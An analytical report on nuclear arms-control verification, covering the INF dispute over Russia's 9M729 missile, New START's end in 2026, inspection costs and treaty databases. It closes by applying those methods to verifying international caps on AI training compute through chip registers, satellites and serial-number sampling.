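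Iklé divided military responses into two kinds, as he had in a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). A restorative response brings the injured country's forces back to where they would have been without the treaty. A punitive response leaves the cheater worse off than if it had complied. He thought restorative responses deterred poorly, and summed up the cheater's view of them as "heads you lose, tails we're even".

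Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose cheating is worth G to a country if nobody notices, the chance of detection is p, and a detected cheater suffers a loss L. The country can then expect to gain

(1 − p) × G − p × L

If the other side only restores the balance, L is zero and the expected gain from cheating is positive for any p below 1. Even with a 90 percent chance of detection, the cheater expects to keep a tenth of G. To deter cheating in that case, the other side has to threaten a loss of more than a ninth of G. If the chance of detection is only 50 percent, the threatened loss has to exceed G. The formula leaves out the cost of the illegal weapons, which would discourage some cheating by itself.

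A country that punishes a violation also makes what Iklé called a "double sacrifice", because it spends more on defence and runs a greater risk of an arms race. To persuade voters and allies to accept this, its government needs evidence that they will regard as authoritative and impartial, which Washington had trouble providing over the INF Treaty.

### Two legal tests of one illegal missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres but allowed missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. Engineers often test naval missiles on land, so the treaty let both sides fly them to any range from a fixed launcher, as long as they did not intend to base them on the ground.

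In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, explained how he thought Russia had used this rule to develop the 9M729 cruise missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. He said Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which was legal for a naval missile. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which was legal for a short-range one. Together the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range, although it never flew the missile that far from a mobile launcher.

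Radar tracks of the flights alone could not prove this, because the Americans also had to show that both launchers had fired the same missile. Russia apparently maintained that the missile tested at long range was a different one. Podvig and Woolf think the United States had convincing evidence that the missiles were identical. It shared the evidence with some NATO allies, who agreed with its conclusion, but never released it to Russia or the public. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that the use of two launchers in the tests partly explains why the Obama administration produced no "smoking gun".

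### Ten years from suspicion to explanation

The dates in the table come mainly from the Congressional Research Service and from Podvig and Woolf.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia starts developing the missile, according to Coats |
| 2008 | The United States notices activity that might break the treaty |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration begins telling members of Congress |
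| 2013 | American diplomats raise the matter privately with Russia |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly accuses Russia, without naming the missile |
| November 2016 | The Special Verification Commission discusses the accusation for the first time |
| December 2016 | Russia apparently begins deploying the missile |
| November 2017 | An American official names the missile as the 9M729 |
| November 2018 | Coats describes the tests in public |

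Some of this delay was reasonable, since the early flights could have been legal tests of a naval missile. It is harder to see why the United States waited until late 2017, three years after making the accusation, to name the missile. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reports that Christopher Ford of the National Security Council named it in a speech at a Washington research centre.

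The State Department said it had privately given Russia plenty of detail, including the test coordinates and the names of the companies that made the missile. Russia must have known which missile the Americans meant. But Podvig and Woolf think the United States made the dispute harder to settle by releasing information piece by piece and, for years, outside the treaty's own commission. The two sides never agreed on the basic facts about the 9M729, whereas in the Krasnoyarsk case they had agreed on where the radar stood and argued about whether it was legal.

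After the Americans named the missile, Russia admitted that it existed but denied that it could fly 500 kilometres. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov described it as an upgraded missile for the short-range Iskander system. He said it had flown less than 480 kilometres when Russia fired it to its maximum range in September 2017.

Russia also accused the United States of using intermediate-range missiles as targets in missile-defence tests, and claimed that armed American drones were really cruise missiles. It objected most to the land-based launchers for American missile interceptors in Romania. The US Navy fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from the same type of launcher, the MK-41, so Moscow argued that the launchers in Romania could fire them too. Washington denied all three charges. Russia had raised the first two as early as 2000 and 2001, so it didn't invent them in response to the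 9M729 accusation.

In January 2019, according to press reports, Russian diplomats in Geneva offered to display the 9M729 and show that it could not fly to a banned range if the United States would show that the launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. The Americans refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting equipment.

Eight days later Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and reporters. It said the 9M729 was slightly longer than an older, permitted missile because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system, not because it carried more fuel. No American or NATO officials came. They were right that seeing a canister proves nothing about the missile's range, but the Geneva offer may have deserved a better answer. If the Americans had been able to measure the missile itself, they could have compared it with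 what they knew about the one fired from the fixed launcher.

### Would inspectors have caught it?

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001, before Russia began the missile programme, by the American estimate. In *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute*, written for the London defence institute RUSI, Darya Dolzikova considers this a serious flaw. She argues that if the Americans had been able to demand an inspection at short notice, Moscow would have found it hard to deny the violation and had less time to finish the missile. She dates the first American suspicions to 2013. If they began in 2008, as the Congressional Research Service reports, inspectors could have had eight years before the missile reached the troops.

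But the treaty's old inspection rights would not have been enough. Negotiators designed them to confirm the destruction of the missiles of the 1980s, and inspectors could visit only declared sites and measure missiles from the outside. A cruise missile's range depends largely on how much fuel it holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile burns half a kilogram of fuel per kilometre and its tank holds 750 kilograms. It can fly 1,500 kilometres, but its owner can limit a test to 480 kilometres by loading only 240 kilograms of fuel. To determine the missile's range, inspectors would have had to look inside it or see its design data. Podvig and Woolf add that the treaty's definition of a cruise missile's range was also vague.

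National technical means had already detected the problem, so an inspection would have been most useful for producing evidence that Washington could show to others. Dolzikova thinks it could also have spared the Americans from revealing secret sources and let Russia save face by saying that it had misunderstood the rules. If Russia had wanted to keep the missile, it would probably have obstructed the inspectors. That would not have ended the programme, but the obstruction would have been easier to explain to allies than classified intelligence.

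### The American response and the end of the INF Treaty

President Obama wanted Russia to return to compliance with the INF Treaty, but he asked it to admit the violation first. Podvig and Woolf note that Russian leaders were not prepared to do this and had expressed reservations about the treaty before. Gorbachev gave up a radar in 1989 because he wanted START, but Putin had no comparable reason to give up the 9M729 missile.

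In December 2017 the Trump administration announced research into an American equivalent of the missile and sanctions on companies that had worked on it. The research complied with the treaty, which banned flight tests but not design studies. Defense Secretary James Mattis had told senators earlier that year that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage. On 20 October 2018 Trump said the United States would leave the treaty. In December his government gave Russia 60 days to comply, and on 2 February 2019 it gave formal notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its own participation the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

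In Iklé's terms, this was a partial restorative response. The United States regained the right to build the missiles Russia already had, but NATO said it had no intention of putting new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. Russia kept the 9M729 and no longer had to deny what the missile could do. A stronger response would have meant deploying missiles that European governments did not want, the sort of sacrifice Iklé doubted democracies would make.

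After the treaty ended, Putin promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region unless the United States did so first. The promise was hard to believe, because by the American count Russia already had several battalions of 9M729s. In August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry said Russia no longer considered itself bound by the promise, and blamed American missile deployments in Europe and Asia.

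### New START without inspectors

New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so the treaty ran for almost six of its 15 years without them. In August 2022, when the Americans wanted to restart inspections, Russia withdrew its bases from them, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from visiting the United States.

In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026), he wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine, and wanted Britain and France to join any future arms control talks. The United States replied that the treaty contained no right to suspend it. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry, but said it would keep to the limits on weapons.

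The United States found Russia in noncompliance and stopped sending its own data. This was about the mildest response available that still penalized Russia. Russia probably lost less than the United States already had, because Russian planners can learn a good deal about American forces from public budgets and congressional debates. A tougher response, such as exceeding the limits, would have released Russia from the part of the treaty it was still observing.

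American intelligence now had to judge the size of the Russian force with NTM alone. In successive compliance reports, the State Department concluded that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. In its report on 2024, however, the department found that Russia had probably been near the limit on deployed warheads for much of that year and might at times have slightly exceeded it.

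Analysts presumably estimated the number of warheads by combining their missile count with other intelligence and what inspectors had learned before 2020. If Russia had 300 missiles with several warheads each, and analysts underestimated half of them by one warhead, they would miss 150 warheads, almost 10 percent of the 1,550 limit. The true total also fluctuates. For example, it rises by 64 when a submarine carrying 16 missiles with four warheads each reloads after repairs. Russia could therefore have gone slightly over the limit for a few weeks without planning to break out of the treaty.

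This was still adequate verification by the standard of the 1970s, since a few dozen extra warheads would not have changed the military balance. Podvig, in russianforces' *Life after New START* (2026), similarly judged that the United States still knew about Russian forces "at least to the extent that matters". But without inspectors to count re-entry vehicles, the State Department could not prove or rule out a small Russian violation.

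### The expiry of February 2026

The two governments had already used the one extension that New START allowed, so only a new agreement or an informal promise could preserve its limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but by January he was saying, "If it expires, it expires."

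Podvig thought the United States should make a counteroffer asking Russia to resume data exchanges and notifications, which can be done without a treaty. Inspections require a treaty, mainly because inspectors need legal immunity in the host country. He expected Russia to refuse but thought the United States would lose nothing by asking. He saw the real obstacle in Washington, where experts and politicians had come to agree that the country needed a larger arsenal. They pointed to China's build-up and Russia's record of noncompliance, and some worried that the public would get used to the limits if they survived without a treaty.

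Axios reported on 5 February that negotiators had talked overnight about continuing to observe the limits, but neither president had approved a deal. The same day, Trump wrote online that he wanted experts to work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). A week later, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did.

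Both countries could now exceed the old limits by loading stored warheads onto the missiles and bombers they already have. The table gives the Federation of American Scientists' estimates of how many warheads each could add.

| Force | Possible extra warheads | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| US bombers | Up to 800 weapons available | Days or weeks for those stored at the bases |
| US submarines | 400 to 500 realistically, 800 to 900 in theory | Many months |
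| US ICBMs | Up to 400 | Several years to refill 50 empty silos |
| Russian ICBMs | About 400 | No estimate |
| Russian submarines | 200 to 300, perhaps more later | No estimate |
| Russian bombers | Hundreds | Fairly quickly |

The Americans could also reopen the four tubes they had converted on each submarine to meet the treaty's limits. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for this work, which is to begin after 1 March 2026. The plan supports Russia's old complaint that the conversions were reversible.

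An American build-up would be close to what Iklé meant by a punitive response, but Podvig expects it to be aimed mainly at China. If the United States would have built up its forces anyway, Russia could hardly see the build-up as a penalty for suspending New START.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that included China. On the day New START expired, China's foreign ministry responded that China's arsenal was nowhere near the size of the US and Russian arsenals and that it would not join disarmament talks for the time being.

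After visiting Beijing in May, Trump again spoke of "denuclearization" but gave few details. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that he rejected a suggestion that he simply wanted to extend New START to China. A few days later, Xi and Putin issued a joint statement calling Washington irresponsible for not working on a replacement for the treaty, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026). They also said that Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield over the United States, threatened strategic stability. In June, Ryabkov told reporters that Moscow had noticed American signals of interest in talks, but that there was no dialogue yet and Washington would first have to change its policy towards Russia (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 2026).

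On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no limits or timetable, and did not mention treaty negotiations. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

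Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), called the outcome useful but "woefully insufficient". In January 2022, the three countries had joined Britain and France in a stronger statement that included the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. All five had been holding regular talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

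The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi's statement before the meeting did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms control. This was one small sign of movement, but Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, which sounds much like the old demand. The day after the summit, Ryabkov told Interfax (2026) that there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with Washington alone or with Washington and Beijing. He also understood that China's position had not changed. In early December, Kimball wrote that no negotiations had begun.

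The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests starting with an agreement to announce missile launches in advance. The United States and Russia already have one, as do Russia and China. A more ambitious step would be a voluntary cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers per country, the same limit as in New START. China would probably stay below it even if it loaded every launcher it has. That makes the cap easy for Beijing to accept but less valuable to Washington, which would be promising not to expand a force already close to 700.

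### Inspections without inspectors

Such a cap would still need verification, and none of the three governments seems likely to admit the others' inspectors soon. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists and Igor Morić of Princeton University have proposed "cooperative technical means" as a substitute for inspections. States would keep watching each other with their own or commercial satellites, but each would also display its weapons in agreed ways to make them easier for the other's satellites to see. Korda and Morić think states could use this to verify the number of silos, mobile launchers and submarine tubes, and to track the number and location of heavy bombers.

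A new agreement could extend START I's displays of mobile missiles to silos. A cap on deployed missiles would not count empty silos, but satellite images cannot show whether a closed silo holds a missile. The watching side could choose a few silos at random and ask the owner to open them as a satellite passed. This would test a declaration that, for example, 100 of 300 silos were empty. If the owner had secretly loaded 20 of those 100, eight requests a year would have about an 84 percent chance of finding at least one of them, provided that the owner could not remove a missile before the satellite arrived.

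Commercial satellites would also help with the problem of evidence. A government can publish a commercial photograph without revealing what its own spy satellites can do, and other countries can buy one to check for themselves. Such photographs might have made it easier for Washington to persuade others of a hidden silo or an extra launcher. They would not have helped with the 9M729, because that dispute was about how far the missile could fly.

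The greatest weakness of cooperative technical means is that they cannot count warheads. New START's inspectors counted them from a few metres away with the nose cone off. No government would display an open missile to satellites, so an agreement based on this method would have to limit launchers and accept uncertainty about what the missiles carry. Both the United States and Russia could then add hundreds of warheads without breaking the agreement. Displays are also poor at revealing undeclared mobile launchers, since an owner who is hiding one will not bring it out on request.

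The plan would also need more cooperation than its name may suggest. The parties would have to agree on what to display, how often and how quickly, and then comply with a rival's requests even when relations are bad. Russia stopped sending even routine data in 2023. Ryabkov has said repeatedly that Moscow will not treat arms control separately from the rest of its relations with Washington. China has voluntarily warned other countries of two long-range missile tests since 2024 but has resisted calls for new agreements that would oblige it to give such warnings.

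## What the missile cases have in common and where they differ

A cap checked only by satellites and displays would return verification to roughly where it stood under SALT II. After SALT II, Washington and Moscow accepted inspections, resident monitors and shared test data, then gave most of them up. The table compares the treaties that one or both sides observed. The yearly figures are each side's quota of short-notice inspections.

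| Treaty | What counted | Visible from space? | Declarations | Inspections a year | Resident inspectors | Main dispute | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Interceptors, their launchers, large radars | Radars and launch sites | None | None | No | Krasnoyarsk radar | US withdrew, 2002 |
| SALT I | ICBM and SLBM launchers | Yes | Submarine totals only | None | No | Size of the SS-19 | Expired, 1977 |
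| SALT II | Launchers, bombers, MIRVed types | Launchers and bombers; MIRVs only in flight tests | Totals by category | None | No | SS-25 and encrypted telemetry | Never in force; US dropped the limits, 1986 |
| INF | All missiles of 500 to 5,500 km | Only in the open | Site by site | 20, then 15, then 10; none after May 2001 | Yes, to 2001 | 9M729 | US withdrew, 2019 |
| START I | Launchers, bombers, warheads attributed by type | Launchers and bombers | Site by site | 28, plus special visits | Yes | Warhead covers, mobile missiles | Expired, 2009 |
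| Moscow Treaty | Deployed warheads, as each side defined them | No | None of its own | None of its own | No | Whether anyone could verify it | New START replaced it, 2011 |
| New START | Launchers, bombers, deployed missiles and their warheads | Launchers and bombers | Site by site | 18; none after March 2020 | No | Converted US launchers, Russia's suspension | Expired, 2026 |

### Patterns and exceptions

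Ease of checking explains how negotiators worded a limit better than it explains which weapons they chose. In the first treaties, governments seem to have limited whatever they could check. They capped silos and submarine tubes, which satellites could count, but not stored warheads. Later, however, the INF Treaty banned the SS-20 because of the threat it posed to Western Europe, although mobile missiles are among the hardest to track, and the Moscow Treaty limited warheads, which no satellite can see. The INF negotiators had already chosen which missiles to limit when they made the treaty easier to verify by banning them outright.

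Under all three treaties with inspections, inspectors checked declarations, and NTM had to find whatever the other side had not declared. Declarations were much more frequent than inspections. In New START's first year, each side carried out 18 inspections and the two exchanged 1,800 notifications, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, or 50 for every inspection. American complaints about declared sites were mostly about carelessness. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* describes the INF violations that the US government listed in 1993. These included two SS-12 missiles still at a base from which they should have been removed, and some SS-20s that were briefly outside the boundaries of the sites where the Soviets were about to destroy them.

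This division of labour can fail badly if NTM miss something. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives an example from outside the missile treaties. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next door. The programme was discovered only after Iraq lost the war. Dozens of states then gave the inspectors wider rights to visit undeclared places, a step the United States and Russia never took for missiles.

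Baker also observes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, and that the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. But inspections expanded suddenly and were later cut back. SALT II had no missile inspections, while the next treaty had inspectors living at a factory gate. The main precedent between the two rivals' alliances, the 1986 Stockholm agreement on military confidence-building, was still recent. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) lists it among earlier accords with on-site inspection. After START I, the two governments agreed first to a treaty without checks and then to one with fewer inspections than START I and no resident monitors.

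The checks each side refused tell us more about what it could bear at home than the ones it accepted, since both governments agreed to every clause they signed. Neither would let inspectors search undeclared buildings, and neither would reveal its mobile missiles in a crisis. Domestic politics could also add checks. Baker cites Gottemoeller's account that New START included telemetry sharing because some senators insisted on it.

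### The track record

Baker finds no known major failure in the verification of the INF Treaty, START I or New START. Neither side is widely thought to have attempted the most serious violation, keeping a force far above the limits. Across the three treaties, he counts only one accusation of a secret and serious violation, which the US made over Russia's 9M729 missile 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect. He tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate even in that case. About five years after the accusation, US officials reportedly said Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet intermediate-range force before the treaty.

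This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because outsiders learn of a secret violation only if somebody detects or reveals it. A list of known violations will therefore tend to make monitoring look effective. Suppose a system catches half of all violations and four take place. On average two come to light, and an observer who knows only about those two will think the system catches everything. Baker himself calls the systems untested against large-scale cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which judges Russian compliance much more harshly, says that even the best of the State Department's yearly compliance reports is only a snapshot.

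Baker's count also leaves out a case that American monitoring missed. The Soviet Union had supplied 72 SS-23s, a type of missile the INF Treaty banned, to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, and had not declared them. According to Hafemeister, the US government first learned of them in early 1990, when East Germany announced it was scrapping its share. The Soviets said they had transferred the missiles before the treaty took effect, and none of the three countries was a party to it. The US government found a "probable" violation and accused the Soviets of negotiating in bad faith. But American negotiators had never asked about such transfers, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing missiles that West Germany owned.

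Whatever the legal answer, American intelligence had overlooked a force nearly a third as large as the 239 SS-23s that the Soviet Union destroyed. "All known attempts were detected" is therefore too generous a summary of the INF Treaty. But the overlooked missiles were fairly small and were in allied countries, so the failure does not mean that Moscow could have hidden hundreds of ICBMs.

There are still good reasons to doubt that anyone hid a much larger force. Baker points out that changes of leadership can bring secret weapons programmes into the open, as happened to varying degrees in South Africa and Iraq. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took over bases and depots, and they had little reason to protect Moscow's secrets. Researchers can also read the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry from 1974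 to 1990. That period covers SALT and the start of the INF Treaty, but not START I. Arms Control Wonk's *The Kataev Archive* (2009) describes ten boxes of official documents and notes on Soviet strategic programmes.

Baker also argues that states want others to know about their nuclear weapons, for deterrence and prestige. This argument is less convincing for a country secretly exceeding a cap, because announcing the extra missiles would give the other side a reason to build more too.

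A better reason is that Washington was quick to accuse Moscow of violations. In 1987 President Reagan charged the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of underground nuclear tests. Hafemeister, who worked on the question at the State Department, recalls that the agencies had split three to three. President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet test site and estimates that better accounted for its geology. A government this ready to suspect Moscow would probably have publicised signs of a large hidden missile force.

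### Counting verification in a database

The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database of arms control agreements since 1817, held at Uppsala University in Sweden. In April 2026, about 60 specialists and students spent two days analysing the database, and several teams published short studies.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It reports that the parties' own inspectors carry out 95 percent of the mechanisms in two-party treaties, while international bodies carry out 47 percent of those in treaties with more members. All ten clauses that protect NTM and all seven bans on concealment are in two-party treaties. The missile treaties' methods were therefore typical of two-party agreements but much less typical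 of arms control in general.

In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used the same 99 mechanisms and found that international bodies run only 21 percent of them but nine of the 13 meant for challenges. That fits the missile treaties, under which neither side could demand to search an undeclared building. Chennery and colleagues attribute the mechanisms to 31 agreements, while the other team attributes them to 33.

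Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, gave 31 agreements a score for "verification intensity" from 0 to 100. They combined six things:

- the number of verification mechanisms
- how deep inspectors' access goes
- whether inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections happen automatically
- provisions on NTM
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover

They gave the first two a weight of 2, automatic inspections and phases a weight of 1.5 each, and the others less. START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol, scored 18.82. Treaties on more dangerous weapons averaged about 14 points more than the rest, but the team thinks politics explains the exceptions better than danger does.

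The decimals make the scores look more precise than they are. START I had much more extensive checks than New START, yet their scores differ by less than two points, and different weights can change the ranking. The scores also measure a treaty's provisions rather than how governments carried them out. New START would get the same score for 2019, when inspectors were visiting bases, as for 2024, when they were not.

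*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, covers 128 agreements and finds that nearly 40 percent have no oversight at all. It counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. The decline is real, but the paper applies its categories loosely. It defines verified compliance as access for an independent body such as the IAEA, yet its examples include INF and START, where the parties inspected each other, and SALT, which had no inspectors. Counting only new agreements also makes the decline look sharper than it was, since START I's inspections continued until 2009.

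The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) concludes from the same data that the binding constraint on agreements is domestic politics, specifically whether anyone at home will work to keep them. It concedes that the dataset cannot identify who will do so. A database of treaty clauses also cannot show whether verification made governments comply.

### Did verification prevent cheating?

Perhaps satellites and inspectors deterred cheating, or perhaps neither side much wanted to cheat. Plenty of evidence supports the second explanation. Both countries made the Moscow Treaty's cuts although it had no verification measures of its own. According to a critique published by the Federation of American Scientists, START was "arms control without pain or sacrifice" and would cut warheads by about a third, from 23,300 to 16,000, instead of the advertised half. By the American estimate, Russia exceeded the warhead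 limit only slightly, if at all, after New START's inspections stopped.

Detection also failed to stop some violations. The Congressional Budget Office pointed out in 1990 that the monitoring system of the SALT years had caught the violations its critics cited against it, but Moscow would not change its behaviour.

In New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, the official then in charge of arms control at the State Department reviewed the American compliance reports from 1984 to 2020. He found that Moscow's record improved when relations were cooperative and worsened as they became hostile again in the 2000s. This supports a political explanation, but INF inspections ended in 2001, at about the time relations worsened, so weaker verification may also explain the decline.

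According to the United States, Russia breached the INF Treaty in the 2010s by testing and deploying the 9M729 missile. Inspections under that treaty had already ended. In the same years, Russia kept to the limits of New START, which allowed up to 18 inspections a year. This suggests that inspections deterred cheating, though Russia may simply have wanted the 9M729 more than it wanted extra long-range warheads. It also had more to lose by breaking New START, which limited the American weapons that could reach Russia from the United States.

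Verification may also have helped by reassuring each side that the other would comply, even if it deterred no one from cheating. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 3, being the only one to comply at 0, and building up its forces at 2 whatever the other side does. If it thinks the other side will comply with probability p, complying is worth 3p, so it will comply only if p is above two-thirds. A government that is 60 percent sure its rival will comply will build up, even though it would prefer that neither did. If inspections raise its confidence to 90 percent, it will comply. The inspectors would then find no cheating, even though the treaty would have failed without them.

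Under START I and in New START's good years, both sides had military reasons to accept the limits, and regular data let them do so without assuming the worst. Inspections probably did more to provide this reassurance than to hold back a government eager to cheat. This may also help explain why the end of inspections in 2020 did not lead to a quick build-up, since each side still had its satellites and nine years of inspection reports. The National Institute for Public Policy says the United States kept to New START's limits until the treaty expired, despite Russia's violations, and apparently continued to do so afterwards.

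### What verification cost

Nobody has a complete account of the costs. *Arms Control* (1991), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, explains that government departments did not always record treaty costs separately and left out the salaries of full-time military staff. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the INF Treaty would cost the United States between $775 million and $1.55 billion over its lifetime, in 1990 dollars, including the cost of destroying American missiles. By 1987 the United States had spent $6.05 billion on the Pershing II and the ground-launched cruise missile, the two main programmes it gave up, according to GAO's *INF Treaty* (1988).

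The next table shows what some of the INF measures cost the United States. The first two rows add the Congressional Budget Office's figures for staff and travel.

| Item | Cost in 1990 dollars |
|---|---|
| One short-notice inspection in the Soviet Union or an allied country | $22,000 to $115,000 |
| One three-week shift of inspectors at Votkinsk | $645,000 to $780,000 |
| The CargoScan X-ray machine, with its development | About $40 million |
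| Protecting American communications near the Soviet inspectors in Utah | About $100 million |

Keeping secrets from the inspectors at Magna cost more than twice as much as the most elaborate machine at Votkinsk. The Soviets flew many of their inspectors on Aeroflot, which saved money but gave the Americans more warning.

Resident monitoring was also the largest recurring cost that the Congressional Budget Office expected under START I. Before the treaty was final, the office assumed there would be monitors at four or five factories in each country and estimated that they would cost the United States $80 million to $210 million a year, more than half of the recurring total. New START had no resident monitors and was cheaper to inspect. The Heritage Foundation's *Congress Must Demand Details of New START Implementation* gives a 2012 budget of just over $8 million for inspection and escort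 teams. The Pentagon expected to spend between $880.5 million and $1.169 billion on the whole treaty over ten years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Quote of the Day* (2012). Much of the spending beyond inspections was presumably for converting and destroying weapons.

None of these figures includes the cost of satellites. Unofficial estimates in 1990 put a single KH-11 imaging satellite at about $1.5 billion, nearly as much as the highest cost estimate for the entire INF Treaty. But the United States would have flown such satellites anyway.

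The cost of having no treaty is even harder to determine. In 2020 the Congressional Budget Office estimated what the United States might spend on larger nuclear forces if New START ended. Breaking Defense's *New START’s Demise Could Cost DoD $439B, Or Nothing* (2020) reports that the estimate ranged from zero to $439 billion, plus up to $28 billion a year for maintenance, depending on how far Washington chose to expand its forces. Inspections cost very little compared with the upper figure, but the saving can be attributed to them only if the two sides would have built up their forces without them.

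## Applying the missile methods to limits on AI computing

The first missile treaties limited silos and submarine launch tubes because each side could count the other's by satellite. Researchers who want international limits on AI have looked for something as easy to count, and many have chosen the specialised computer chips that developers use to train AI models. If the United States and China agreed to cap the compute, or computing power, that anyone in either country may use to train a single model, each government would have to check that the other's companies and armed forces were keeping to the cap.

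### Why count chips

Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. They measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as an addition. Training also takes data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those in secret. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that chips are easier to control because they are physical objects. Most of the best AI chips also come from a few factories, mainly those of the company TSMC in Taiwan.

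The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone, has drafted an agreement of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ceiling is low enough that it would have prohibited the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

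A chip that performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a round figure for recent hardware, would take a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach 10^24 operations. A thousand chips would take 12 days, and 100,000 would take less than three hours.

### Registers, satellites and factory gates

Each state would first declare its chips. In the system Baker sketches, a register lists every advanced AI chip by type, location and serial number, as well as the machines that make the chips. Owners may keep the chips only in factories, data centres, warehouses and disposal sites, or in transit for a limited time. START I restricted mobile missiles in much the same way. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the United States and China already expect some self-reporting from AI developers, but that this does not replace outside checks.

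Countries would use national technical means to look for undeclared data centres. A large one needs a substation and a lot of cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity its chips use turns into heat. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, 100,000 chips draw 150 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But 1,000 chips draw only 1.5 megawatts, which would not look odd at an ordinary factory. Satellites are therefore much better at finding one secret site with 100,000 chips than a hundred sites with 1,000 each. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites too.

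Portal monitoring would move from missile plants to chip factories. At Votkinsk the Americans could ignore any railcar shorter than 14 metres, but a worker could carry an AI chip out in a pocket. Counting chips on the production line would therefore matter more than watching the gate. Baker suggests fitting instruments to the machines and checking whether the factory buys more materials than its declared output requires. Washington and Beijing would also need monitors at factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory, a diplomatic problem that the missile treaties never had.

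Monitoring factories would not account for chips already in use. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies and police to trace those chips through sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Some will be hard to find. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a February 2025 case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips.

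### Checking 300 chips out of 100,000

Serial numbers would let inspectors test the register without counting every chip. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and has secretly moved 1 percent of them elsewhere. Inspectors choose 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. By the same reasoning as in the Votkinsk example, their chance of finding at least one chip missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent.

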